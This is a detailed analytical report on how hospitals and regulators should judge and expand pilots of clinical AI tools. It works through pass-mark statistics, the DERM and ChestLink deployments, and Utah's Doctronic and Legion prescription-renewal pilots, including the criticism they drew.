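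The 88% requirement for concordance allows for over-escalation. At setting A, the tool is right about only 900 of every 1,000 check-ins, and nearly all of its errors are over-escalations. Requiring 95% would push the hospital towards a tool that escalates less.

Patient outcomes are hard to judge in a pilot of 100 patients. If 30 of them have an emergency visit, the true rate could be from about 21% to 40%, and if the tool raised the rate by a third, the increase could easily go unnoticed. The signatory learns more from reading the individual cases than from the total.

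### More patients, new settings or less review

A hospital can expand a pilot by enrolling more patients like those already in it, using the tool at new sites or for new conditions, or reviewing fewer of the tool's decisions, and each carries a different risk.

Enrolling more patients from the same wards shouldn't change the tool's error rates much, but it gives the nurse more escalations to handle. In the pilot, a nurse had about 12 a day and could phone everyone quickly. With 1,000 patients, she has 116 a day and time for 120, so the pilot's response times are a poor guide to how long patients will wait.

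Error rates may change at a new site even if the queue is manageable. DERM, an AI system from Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of suspicious moles and other skin lesions. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) reported in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* that the same version of DERM marked 26.8% of cases for discharge at a hospital trust in Birmingham, England, and 17.8% at one in West Suffolk.

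When a tool expands beyond its pilot group, a change in equipment can matter as much as a change in patients. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which works with an ordinary smartphone. The company wants it used in pharmacies and community clinics. The hospital version relies on trained staff and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that clips onto the phone, and an audit found that even those staff had taken a few photographs with the wrong kind of lens. DERM Zero has its own European certification, but a buyer would still need results from ordinary phone photographs of people whom no GP had examined first.

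If nurses review fewer of the tool's decisions, the tool makes the same errors but more of them reach patients. During the pilot, if the tool wrongly closes a check-in at noon, the nurse who reads it that evening can phone the patient. Good outcomes in the pilot therefore depend on both the tool and the nurse, so the evidence for removing her review must come from the tool's decisions before she corrected them.

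It is best to make one change at a time. If the hospital adds 900 patients and stops reading closed check-ins in the same week, missed escalations could rise without anyone noticing.

### How often a pass mark approves the wrong tool

Suppose a hospital requires a tool to handle at least 95% of 300 test cases safely, which allows 15 failures. The tool's true rate of safe handling, *s*, is the share it would get right over a very large number of cases. Its result on 300 will vary around that by luck. If the cases are independent, the chance of passing is:

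P(pass) = the sum, for *k* from 0 to 15, of C(300, *k*) × (1 − *s*)ᵏ × *s*³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of failures and C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* cases fail. The table gives the result for this pass mark and two alternatives.

| Pass mark | Tool that is 93% safe | Tool that is 95% safe | Tool that is 97% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15 failures in 300 | 10.3% | 56.8% | 98.0% |
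| At most 12 failures in 300 | 2.1% | 26.1% | 87.9% |
| At most 50 failures in 1,000 | 0.6% | about 54% | over 99.9% |

A tool that falls short of the standard therefore passes about one time in ten. If 20 hospitals each test the same 93% tool, about two will approve it, and the vendor will probably cite those two approvals. Allowing only 12 failures cuts false approvals to 2%, but it rejects a good tool one time in eight. Testing 1,000 cases is the only option in the table that lowers both error rates.

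A tool that is exactly 95% safe will meet a 95% threshold in a pilot little more than half the time. A hospital that requires 95% should therefore look for a tool it expects to exceed that level.

The choice of cases matters even more than the pass mark. Because 98% of ordinary check-ins need no clinician, a tool that never escalated anyone would almost certainly pass a test of ordinary check-ins. The 300 cases should therefore be ones in which the patient needed help. A pilot with 100 patients would take about 150 days to produce them.

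A high average can also hide fatal errors. According to Thomas and colleagues, melanoma accounts for about 1% of skin cancers and 90% of skin cancer deaths, so a tool that missed every melanoma could still catch 99% of skin cancers. DERM's makers therefore set separate sensitivity targets: at least 95% for melanoma and for squamous cell carcinoma, which is also dangerous, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, which is common and rarely fatal, and for two kinds of pre-cancer. The heart-failure tool needs a separate limit for chest pain for the same reason. If patients mention chest pain in ten of 10,000 check-ins and the tool closes all ten, overall concordance falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ten real cases are too few to test whether the tool meets that limit, so staff have to add planted and simulated ones.

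Repeated checking makes false approvals much more common. Suppose the hospital checks the results after 100, 200 and 300 cases, and expands the first time the tool scores at least 95%. The 93% tool then gets approved 35% of the time instead of 10%. Most of these approvals come at the first check, which the tool passes 29% of the time because luck counts for more in a small sample. Starting again after each failure is no better, since with five separate attempts at 300 cases, the same tool passes at least once 42% of the time.

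A hospital can still check early for signs of harm, since stopping a pilot early can't approve a bad tool. If it also wants the option of early approval, it needs a much stricter threshold for that early check. Allowing at most one failure in the first 100 cases would approve the 93% tool only 0.6% of the time.

### DERM: discharge without a second reader

The NHS's use of DERM is probably the best-documented case of a health service withdrawing human review from an AI tool. A GP refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, clinic staff photograph it, and DERM classifies the photograph. If DERM flags the lesion, a hospital dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM labels it benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a dermatologist, which in effect closes the case, as the heart-failure tool does.

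From July 2021 to October 2022, consultants working with Skin Analytics checked every case that DERM had marked for discharge in Birmingham and West Suffolk. They could overturn the decision and send the case to the hospital. The company replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022.

| Version and hospital | Marked for discharge | Overturned by the second reader | Cancers among those overturned |
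|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 | 11 |
| A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 | 1 |
| B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 | 0 |
| B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 | 0 |

With version B, the second readers sent 734 patients to hospital dermatologists, and the hospitals recorded no cancer among them. Thomas and colleagues, several of whom work for Skin Analytics, concluded that the evidence supported removing the second read for low-risk lesions. As an example of a criterion for removing it, they gave performance at or above the target sensitivity for at least six months at two or more sites. This is more specific than most published rules, but they published it in the same paper as the results that met it.

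The rule also sets no minimum level of certainty for the result. Version B identified all 58 melanomas in Birmingham and all 18 in West Suffolk, but the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 93.8% and 82.4%, so neither hospital's data alone could rule out a sensitivity below the 95% target. Version A correctly labelled 133 of 140 melanomas in Birmingham, which is exactly 95%, with a confidence interval of 90% to 97.6%.

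In a commentary of the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised a more serious problem. Between the two software versions, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software can't change how many patients have cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that many were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the company analysed the data. They also note that DERM never assessed 24.7% of the 14,500 cases, and that the paper doesn't break down the reasons in detail. In their view, the evidence did not support using the AI alone.

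In *Response*, Thomas's team accepted that the point about missing diagnoses was partly right but said it did not substantially undermine the results. They added that DERM was still exceeding its targets on about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS deployments. Anderson and colleagues did not show that DERM had missed any cancer. But a finding of no cancers is persuasive only once the biopsy results are in, so a hospital should set its analysis date late enough to include them.

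NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) conditionally approved DERM. (NICE advises the NHS in England on which treatments and technologies to use.) Trusts can use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't do so. The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, though neither of the main comparison studies had tested whether the two were equivalent.

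NICE also requires a clinician to review cases in people with black or brown skin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions in patients with the two darkest skin types, and only one was a skin cancer. DERM referred it correctly, but a single cancer is almost no evidence either way. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that this review typically affects 2–4% of patients, so keeping it adds little work. Other hospitals could likewise withdraw review only for the groups with enough evidence.

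NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises trusts to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It gives no numeric threshold for confidence, so one trust could remove the second reader after two weeks and another after a year, both following the advice in good faith. Utah's prescription-renewal pilots do have numeric criteria.

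Published estimates allow a rough calculation of the resources the second read uses to find each extra cancer. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 10,000 referrals contain about 600 cancers. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second reader raises this to about 98%, or 18 more cancers. Skin Analytics estimates that the second read uses the equivalent of about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for the same number of referrals. That comes to 50 appointments and about £3,300 for each extra cancer. These figures are crude, partly because about a quarter of lesions aren't suitable for DERM. Whether the second read is worthwhile depends largely on how many of the 18 are melanomas.

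An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, an English research collaboration, found that costs and health effects were slightly better at every site without the second read, but the study was broadly inconclusive because the data were inconsistent.

Twenty-five English trusts already use DERM. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that it is going live in all 18 trusts in the South East from autumn 2026, which adds a population of 9 million. The company says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and finds about 98% of skin cancers.

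### ChestLink: autonomy for the clearest cases

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read all the others.

Oxipit starts at each hospital by running its ChestLink software on past X-rays, often a couple of years' worth, which takes three weeks to three months. This shows what share of the hospital's X-rays the software could clear, and staff examine each possible miss. ChestLink then writes preliminary reports on new X-rays, and hospital and company staff check them before it is allowed to report alone, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* says that before certification, the software had spent more than a year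 under supervision at several pilot sites and processed over 500,000 X-rays.

In a Danish study of 1,529 patients published in 2023, ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of normal X-rays from radiologists' work. The lead researcher told AuntMinnie that his team found no X-ray on which ChestLink had made a major mistake. By the rule of three, the true rate of major mistakes could still be up to about 0.2%, or 200 a year in a department that takes 100,000 X-rays. Oxipit, the company that makes ChestLink, reports that it could clear 15–20% of about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands with 99.9% sensitivity. The Swedish company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and says it will continue to develop ChestLink, which has a European certificate for autonomous use.

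The heart-failure hospital could withdraw review in the same selective way. In the invented pilot data, 8,000 of the 8,840 closed check-ins had low risk scores, and these contained five of the 20 misses. If the nurse stopped reading them, she would save about 90% of her reading time and still see the check-ins with the other 15 misses. But she would not see a check-in that scored low because speech recognition had lost the word "breathless". With 1,000 patients, about one miss would go unread every two days.

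### Randomised stepwise rollout

A hospital group can learn more from an expansion if it introduces the tool one site at a time, in random order. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

| | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Nurses | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital B | Nurses | Nurses | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Hospital C | Nurses | Nurses | Nurses | Tool | Tool |
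| Hospital D | Nurses | Nurses | Nurses | Nurses | Tool |

Suppose 20% of hospital A's patients are readmitted within 30 days in the summer, before the tool is introduced, and 23% in January to March, after it is in use. If readmissions at hospitals C and D, where nurses still follow patients, rise from 20% to 25% over the same months, winter is a more likely cause of hospital A's increase than the tool, and the tool may have helped. Without that comparison, the tool would appear to have done harm.

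Drawing lots to decide which hospitals get the tool first matters because keen hospitals tend to volunteer first, and they often have better staffing, which could make the tool look more effective than it is. Comparing only two practices can also mislead. The Penn texting pilot found an apparent benefit that way, but it disappeared in a randomised trial across 30 practices.

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, say the design's main advantages are that its estimates adjust for changes over time and that every site is guaranteed to get the tool eventually. The design uses more resources than a trial in which half the sites never get the tool. Park and colleagues, all IBM employees, also advise that developers should ideally not evaluate their own tools.

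A staggered rollout across four hospitals can reveal only large effects. Patients in one hospital share the same staff and routines, so 4,000 patients across the four give much less information than 4,000 separate patients would. The timetable also creates pressure to continue, so each step should depend on the expansion criteria. If hospital B fails them in March, hospital C shouldn't start in April. A region with 18 trusts, like the NHS South East, has enough sites to make the method worthwhile.

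### Checks that continue after the expansion

Once the nurse stops reading every closed check-in, she should keep reading a random sample. With 1,000 patients, a sample of 30 records a day takes her an hour. If the tool still misses two patients a day, she should find about two misses in 30 days, or about six if the rate triples.

The hospital might decide to act when the reviewer finds five or more misses in a month. At the normal miss rate, chance alone would produce that many in about one month in 18. If the rate tripled, she would find five or more in the first month 73% of the time, assuming she recognises every miss in her sample. By the end of that month, the tool would have missed about 120 more patients than usual, so a sample of this size is a poor check on sudden failure, though it is a good one on slow decline.

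To catch sudden failures, the hospital needs signals it can count every day without a clinician, such as missing weights, unanswered calls, one-word replies and escalations. If the tool normally escalates 116 of 1,000 daily check-ins, chance variation should leave the count between about 96 and 136 on 19 days in 20. If the count fell to 70, the hospital would know within a day that something had changed, perhaps because of a faulty data feed or a new release of the language model. These checks also help with drift, the gradual change in patients or data that makes old error rates unreliable.

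*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development, and few of them monitored tools in live use. It concluded that monitoring was more useful when a hospital had linked it to corrective action. For the heart-failure tool, monitoring might be linked to action as follows.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
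| The tool closes a check-in that mentions chest pain, fainting or breathlessness at rest | Switch it off; nurses take over all the patients |
| The nurse finds five or more misses in 30 days | Return to the supervised pilot, with fewer patients and a nurse reading every closed check-in |
| Escalations fall outside 96 to 136 on two days running | Engineers check the data feed and the software version that day |
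| Reviewers catch fewer than 32 of 40 planted errors | Treat recent safety figures as unreliable and add a second reader |
| Nurses fail to clear the queue on three days in a week | Stop enrolment until the rota changes |

A hospital needs enough staff to return to the pilot after expanding. For 1,000 patients, reading every closed check-in would take more than 29 hours of nurses' time a day, or about four nurses. If the hospital has moved those nurses to other wards, it can't simply go back. Before expanding, it should decide which patients would leave the tool first and which staff would follow them.

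### Which updates restart the pilot

An update can improve a tool's main result and still change who gets care. When DERM moved from version A to version B, its specificity for benign lesions in Birmingham rose from 49% to 73%, and the share of cases it marked for discharge rose from 27% to 41%. Its sensitivity for all lesions that should be referred, including pre-cancers and unusual moles, fell from 93% to 87%. The company made the change while second readers were still checking every discharge and could catch new errors. Without those checks, version B, which had no record on live patients, would have discharged about 50% more patients than version A.

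In the United States, a device maker can get some updates approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, it tells the FDA which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and how the changes could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those changes without a new submission. PHTI welcomes this as part of a shift from approving fixed versions towards monitoring tools in use.

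Like FDA clearance, such a plan covers only the maker's part of the sign-off, and it doesn't help with a tool the FDA never reviewed. The hospital's signatory should ask for the plan, because it lists the updates to expect, and then decide what to repeat for each update.

| Change to the heart-failure tool | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a display that only staff see | A brief check of the new release |
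| Staff change the weight limit | The test on past cases, the staffing estimate and the sign-off |
| The vendor replaces the language model or rewrites its instructions | The test on past cases, simulated calls, and a supervised pilot with a nurse reading every closed check-in |
| The hospital adds Spanish speakers or kidney patients | Every stage, for the new group |
| The tool starts advising patients on their medicines | Every stage, for everyone |

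Testing a new version takes less work if staff run it and the old one on the same saved check-ins. If the two versions disagree on 150 of 10,000, clinicians can review those 150 first. This won't reveal errors that both versions make. Saved check-ins also can't test a new model's questions, so a tool that talks to patients needs at least a short pilot after its model changes.

Participants at PHTI's workshop discussed a lighter approach. A company would validate a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, and later versions using the same logic would only need to show that they conform to it. This could work for a fixed dosing rule, but it is less convincing for a language model, because a new version can keep the same logic for breathlessness yet fail to recognise that a patient who says "a bit puffed" is describing it.

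### How fast to expand

PHTI makes a serious case for moving faster. About 120 million American adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four has it under control. PHTI argues that AI will deliver its full value only with more autonomy than most current products have. Participants in its workshop concluded that new tools should scale quickly to high-risk patients, even if testing starts with healthier ones. One participant warned that unrealistic demands for evidence could deny care to the people who need it most. PHTI also suggests safety floors, which are minimum standards that tighten if harm increases and become more targeted as people learn how a tool fails.

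Delay harms patients in England too. According to NHS England, more than 650,000 people were urgently referred for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within 28 days. NICE says people with painful skin conditions such as psoriasis wait longer because urgent referrals, most of which turn out not to be cancer, fill the clinics. Re-reading harmless moles leaves dermatologists less time to treat these patients.

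The reason to expand cautiously is that some harms are too rare to show up in a pilot. Suppose a fault in the heart-failure tool will seriously injure one patient in 2,000. A pilot of 100 patients has a 95% chance of producing no injuries. If the hospital group then enrols 20,000 people at once, about ten will be injured, possibly before anyone connects the cases. If it instead pauses at 1,000 patients for a few months, it has a 39% chance of seeing at least one injury before expanding further. At 5,000 patients, the chance is 92%.

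Small error rates also add up across many patients. According to Stanciuc, Skin Analytics' monitoring data show that DERM is 99.5% accurate in ruling out skin cancer, and the company expects the South East rollout to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each of those is a patient whom DERM has cleared, and one in 200 of them has skin cancer, about 135 people a year would go home with an undetected cancer and advice to return if the lesion changed.

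That number isn't enough to decide the question, because dermatologists miss cancers too. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, which NHS England commissioned, put DERM's accuracy in ruling out melanoma at 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients face to face. The two figures come from different patients, so the comparison is indirect, but if it is even roughly right, sending everyone to a dermatologist would not have reduced the number of missed melanomas.

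A hospital can ease much of the dispute by treating enrolling more patients and reviewing fewer decisions as separate steps. It can enrol patients fairly quickly, which brings most of the benefits of access, and keep most of the protection by having a nurse still read the closed check-ins. It can then reduce her reading group by group as the evidence comes in. This costs money for some months and requires a nurse to do the reading. Where there isn't one, PHTI's comparison with the care that patients actually get matters most.

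Cautious hospitals tend to overlook that starting with sicker patients would show them sooner how often the tool misses serious cases. If 6% of these patients' check-ins need a clinician instead of 2%, the pilot collects 300 serious cases in 50 days rather than 150 days. But each miss is also more likely to be fatal, so the hospital should keep full review longest for these patients.

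## Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilots as a worked case

Utah is testing an AI system in stages on real patients' prescriptions. The system, from the telehealth company Doctronic, decides whether to renew a prescription or pass the request to a physician. At first, a physician approves every renewal. If the results are good enough, the system will renew prescriptions by itself and physicians will check only a sample. A missed escalation here means that the system decides to renew a prescription when it should have passed the request to a physician.

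Seven months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. PHTI's description of a pilot with no human involved applies only to the planned final stage.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* waives some of the state's licensing rules for 12 months so that software can authorise prescription renewals. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

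### How a renewal works and who answers for it

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

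The list of about 190 drugs ranges from hay fever tablets to the blood thinner apixaban. It includes furosemide, a water tablet that many heart-failure patients take. A patient who runs out early may have been taking extra because of breathlessness, so a routine-looking renewal request can be a warning sign.

Two state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed the agreement, which has no place for a clinician's signature. The state says several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and that the final version included many of their suggestions. This review falls short of clinical sign-off because the agreement doesn't name a clinician who has accepted the remaining risk.

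Each renewal carries a physician's name, and patients keep their right to sue. But while the waiver lasts, the state's licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided she had no direct contact with the patient. The state says in the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the signed text.

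Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a comparison with clinicians on 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from prescription renewal because it mostly concerns new complaints. The study therefore shows little about whether the system would notice that someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years is overdue for a kidney test. Doctronic's proposal does not include a silent trial on renewal requests, so most of the relevant evidence had to come from the pilot.

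### The three phases in the agreement

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy (pre-issuance review) |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards (retrospective review) |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase but gives no figures for them. In phase one, they are the share of requests the AI approves, its concordance with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The office says a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance, but Doctronic had no published thresholds to meet. The office must approve the move to phase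 two, so that decision depends on its judgement.

None of these benchmarks measures what happens to patients afterwards. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement does not require it to phone patients or search hospital records. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate will probably go to her own doctor or a hospital, and Doctronic may never hear about it. In an update about three months after launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is mildly reassuring, but much weaker evidence than following up every patient would provide.

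Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug during phase one, but the signed agreement sets a single total of 250 patients. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, which matches the Becker's account.

The new rule is considerably safer. Suppose 3% of requests are for drugs that prevent blood clots. Under a single total of 250, physicians would have reviewed about eight of these requests before the AI could renew the drugs alone. The new rule requires them to review 250. Physicians could still miss differences between drugs in the same group. If the heart and blood pressure drugs form one group, for example, common tablets such as amlodipine could account for nearly all of its 250 cases.

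It also matters whether the count is of patients or prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. So 250 prescriptions may cover far fewer than 250 people, and if the system gets one patient's history wrong, it may repeat the mistake in all of that patient's renewals.

Phase two has a similar discrepancy. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but unless he has done so, the signed version applies.

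### Legion Health's numeric criteria

Legion Health, a psychiatry company, has a separate agreement for a narrower set of drugs. Its AI renews maintenance treatments such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Legion's agreement sets pass marks, unlike Doctronic's. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and the AI passes if the physician agrees with it in more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions go out, and the pass mark rises to more than 99%. After that, they check a random sample each month.

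Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements in 250, because five would be exactly 98% agreement. In the second stage, it can have at most nine in 1,000. The chance of passing depends on the tool's true rate of agreement, and the calculation used for the hospital's pass mark gives these results.

| True agreement with physicians | Passes the first stage | Passes the second stage |
|---|---|---|
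| 97% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The first stage is a weak filter, since a tool with 97% physician agreement, which is below the standard, would pass about one time in eight. The second stage would almost certainly stop it, but by then its renewals would be reaching patients before anyone reviewed them. In 1,000 requests, physicians would dispute about 30 of its decisions. A tool with exactly 99% agreement has only about a 41% chance of passing both stages. Its maker would want another attempt, so the state should decide in advance whether to allow one, and require new cases if so.

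The four disagreements permitted in the first stage could involve four overdue blood tests or four suicidal patients, so serious errors need their own limit. But 250 cases are too few to show that a strict limit has been met. If physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three excludes only rates above 1.2%. If they find none in 1,000, it excludes rates above 0.3%.

### Doctronic's first five months

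In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

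Applying those percentages to 1,000 requests gives the following table.

| | Physician: renew | Physician: needs more information or a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| AI: renew | 655 | 65 |
| AI: escalate | 87 | 193 |

If the physicians were right, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a clinician's attention and the AI escalated 193 of them. Its sensitivity was therefore about 75%, its specificity 88% and its overall concordance 85%. (Fierce Healthcare says the 69% refers to "clinical escalations". If the AI escalated some requests for other reasons, such as an unreadable label, these figures would shift a little.)

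The 75% sensitivity is lower than the headline figure of 91%, but it overstates the problem in one respect, because a physician who asks for a blood result may still approve the renewal. The office also says that the disagreements it had seen after about three months carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But if physicians had not reviewed renewals before they were issued, those 65 prescriptions would have gone out without the information the physician wanted. In phase three, a monthly sample of 5–10% would include only about three to six of them.

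Some reports give 97% agreement instead of 91%. Fierce Healthcare explains that when the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the request. The 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians found appropriate.

Counting this way can only raise the score, because the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. If the second physician had read every case, they might also have asked for more information in 9% of them. Both physicians had doubts about 3%, so each would have doubted another 6% that the other approved, and both would have approved 85% of the renewals. The 91% is the better figure to use because it is the share of renewals that a single reviewer would have approved unchanged.

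Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number matters because it affects how precisely the agreement rate can be estimated. If the AI had recommended 72 renewals out of 100 requests, the true agreement rate could be between about 82% and 96%. With 720 out of 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%. The state should publish the count, both overall and for each group of drugs.

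Even the more favorable figure, 97%, would miss Legion's first threshold of more than 98%. The comparison is imperfect because Legion's reviewers may define agreement differently. Still, if the state considers 98% necessary for antidepressants, it should either require the same for blood thinners or explain why a lower figure would be acceptable.

The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, offer another reading of the results, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is sensible because physicians differ over borderline cases, so no tool could satisfy all of them. But the reviewers worked from information the AI had collected, so they wouldn't know about a patient's new kidney disease if the AI hadn't asked about it.

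The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been scrupulous, and they asked for more information in 9% of cases, which suggests that they were not approving everything. But their employer earns money from renewals and wants to reach phase two, and automation bias would also push them toward approval. The office has started an independent review. It will be most informative if the independent reviewers can see patients' medical records or phone some of the patients, because rereading the same transcripts would leave the same gaps.

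Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was overcautious. That may be reasonable, given that 31% of escalations seemed unnecessary. But the tuned system would have a different threshold, so physicians should restart the count of 250. The office said in its data sheet that it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

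### The physicians' objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also objected to treating renewals as paperwork, arguing that each one requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that patients who renew without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

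The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

That answer justifies continuing phase one, as long as the physicians review carefully. It does less to address the board's main worry, that an AI would renew prescriptions without a physician. The board had the stronger case on consultation, and the state has in effect conceded this, since the office later formed a working group with the board.

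The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, took a more moderate position in June. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety, but did not ask for suspension. It argued, rightly, it seems, that concordance alone does not establish safety and that the renewals physicians had questioned were a reason to keep physicians involved.

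Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board's call for suspension. It warned that physicians in a high-volume service may approve whatever the AI recommends, and it wanted regulators to require records of when clinicians override it. The Doctronic agreement partly meets that demand by requiring the company to log every decision and report agreement rates monthly, but those reports wouldn't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

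Commentators in medical journals focused on the law. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract left Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget. She also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said courts had not yet settled whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would. Mello is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers, which gives at least one prominent critic a way to influence the pilots.

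Sara Gerke and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that monitoring treatment and adjusting doses are better left to licensed professionals, according to Public Citizen's summary. Public Citizen also cites both commentaries for the view that autonomous prescribing software is probably a medical device that needs federal scrutiny. The FDA had taken no position by January 2026, when Becker's Hospital Review reported the agency's statement that the matter was outside its remit. Utah can waive only state rules, so the agreement would not protect Doctronic if the FDA later asserted jurisdiction.

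The state's best argument is that the care patients get now has gaps. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that covering clinicians often approve renewals with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Even if that figure is roughly right, only some of those deaths involve difficulty getting a renewal. The office acknowledged in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

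### Medical records and riskier drugs

The May memorandum was mainly about whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' medical records. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but a full record may include kidney tests, new diagnoses and a doctor's note to stop a drug. The office considered changing nothing. It also considered allowing a renewal only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. It chose a middle option, which was to have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients declined them.

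The office reasoned that the stricter rule would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That premise is doubtful because the list includes furosemide and lisinopril, for which doctors routinely check kidney function and blood salts. The memorandum itself proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, another drug on the list. The memorandum also relies on a physician reviewing every renewal, which will no longer happen if the pilot advances.

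The pilot's results also support a stricter rule, since physicians gave missing information, such as laboratory results, as their reason for questioning renewals. The office feared this rule would shut out people without a regular doctor. But those patients could have taken the free telehealth appointment, so only people who refused both options would have lost access. The softer rule seems adequate while physicians approve every renewal, but Doctronic should have to obtain the record or hold the appointment before its AI renews drugs like these alone.

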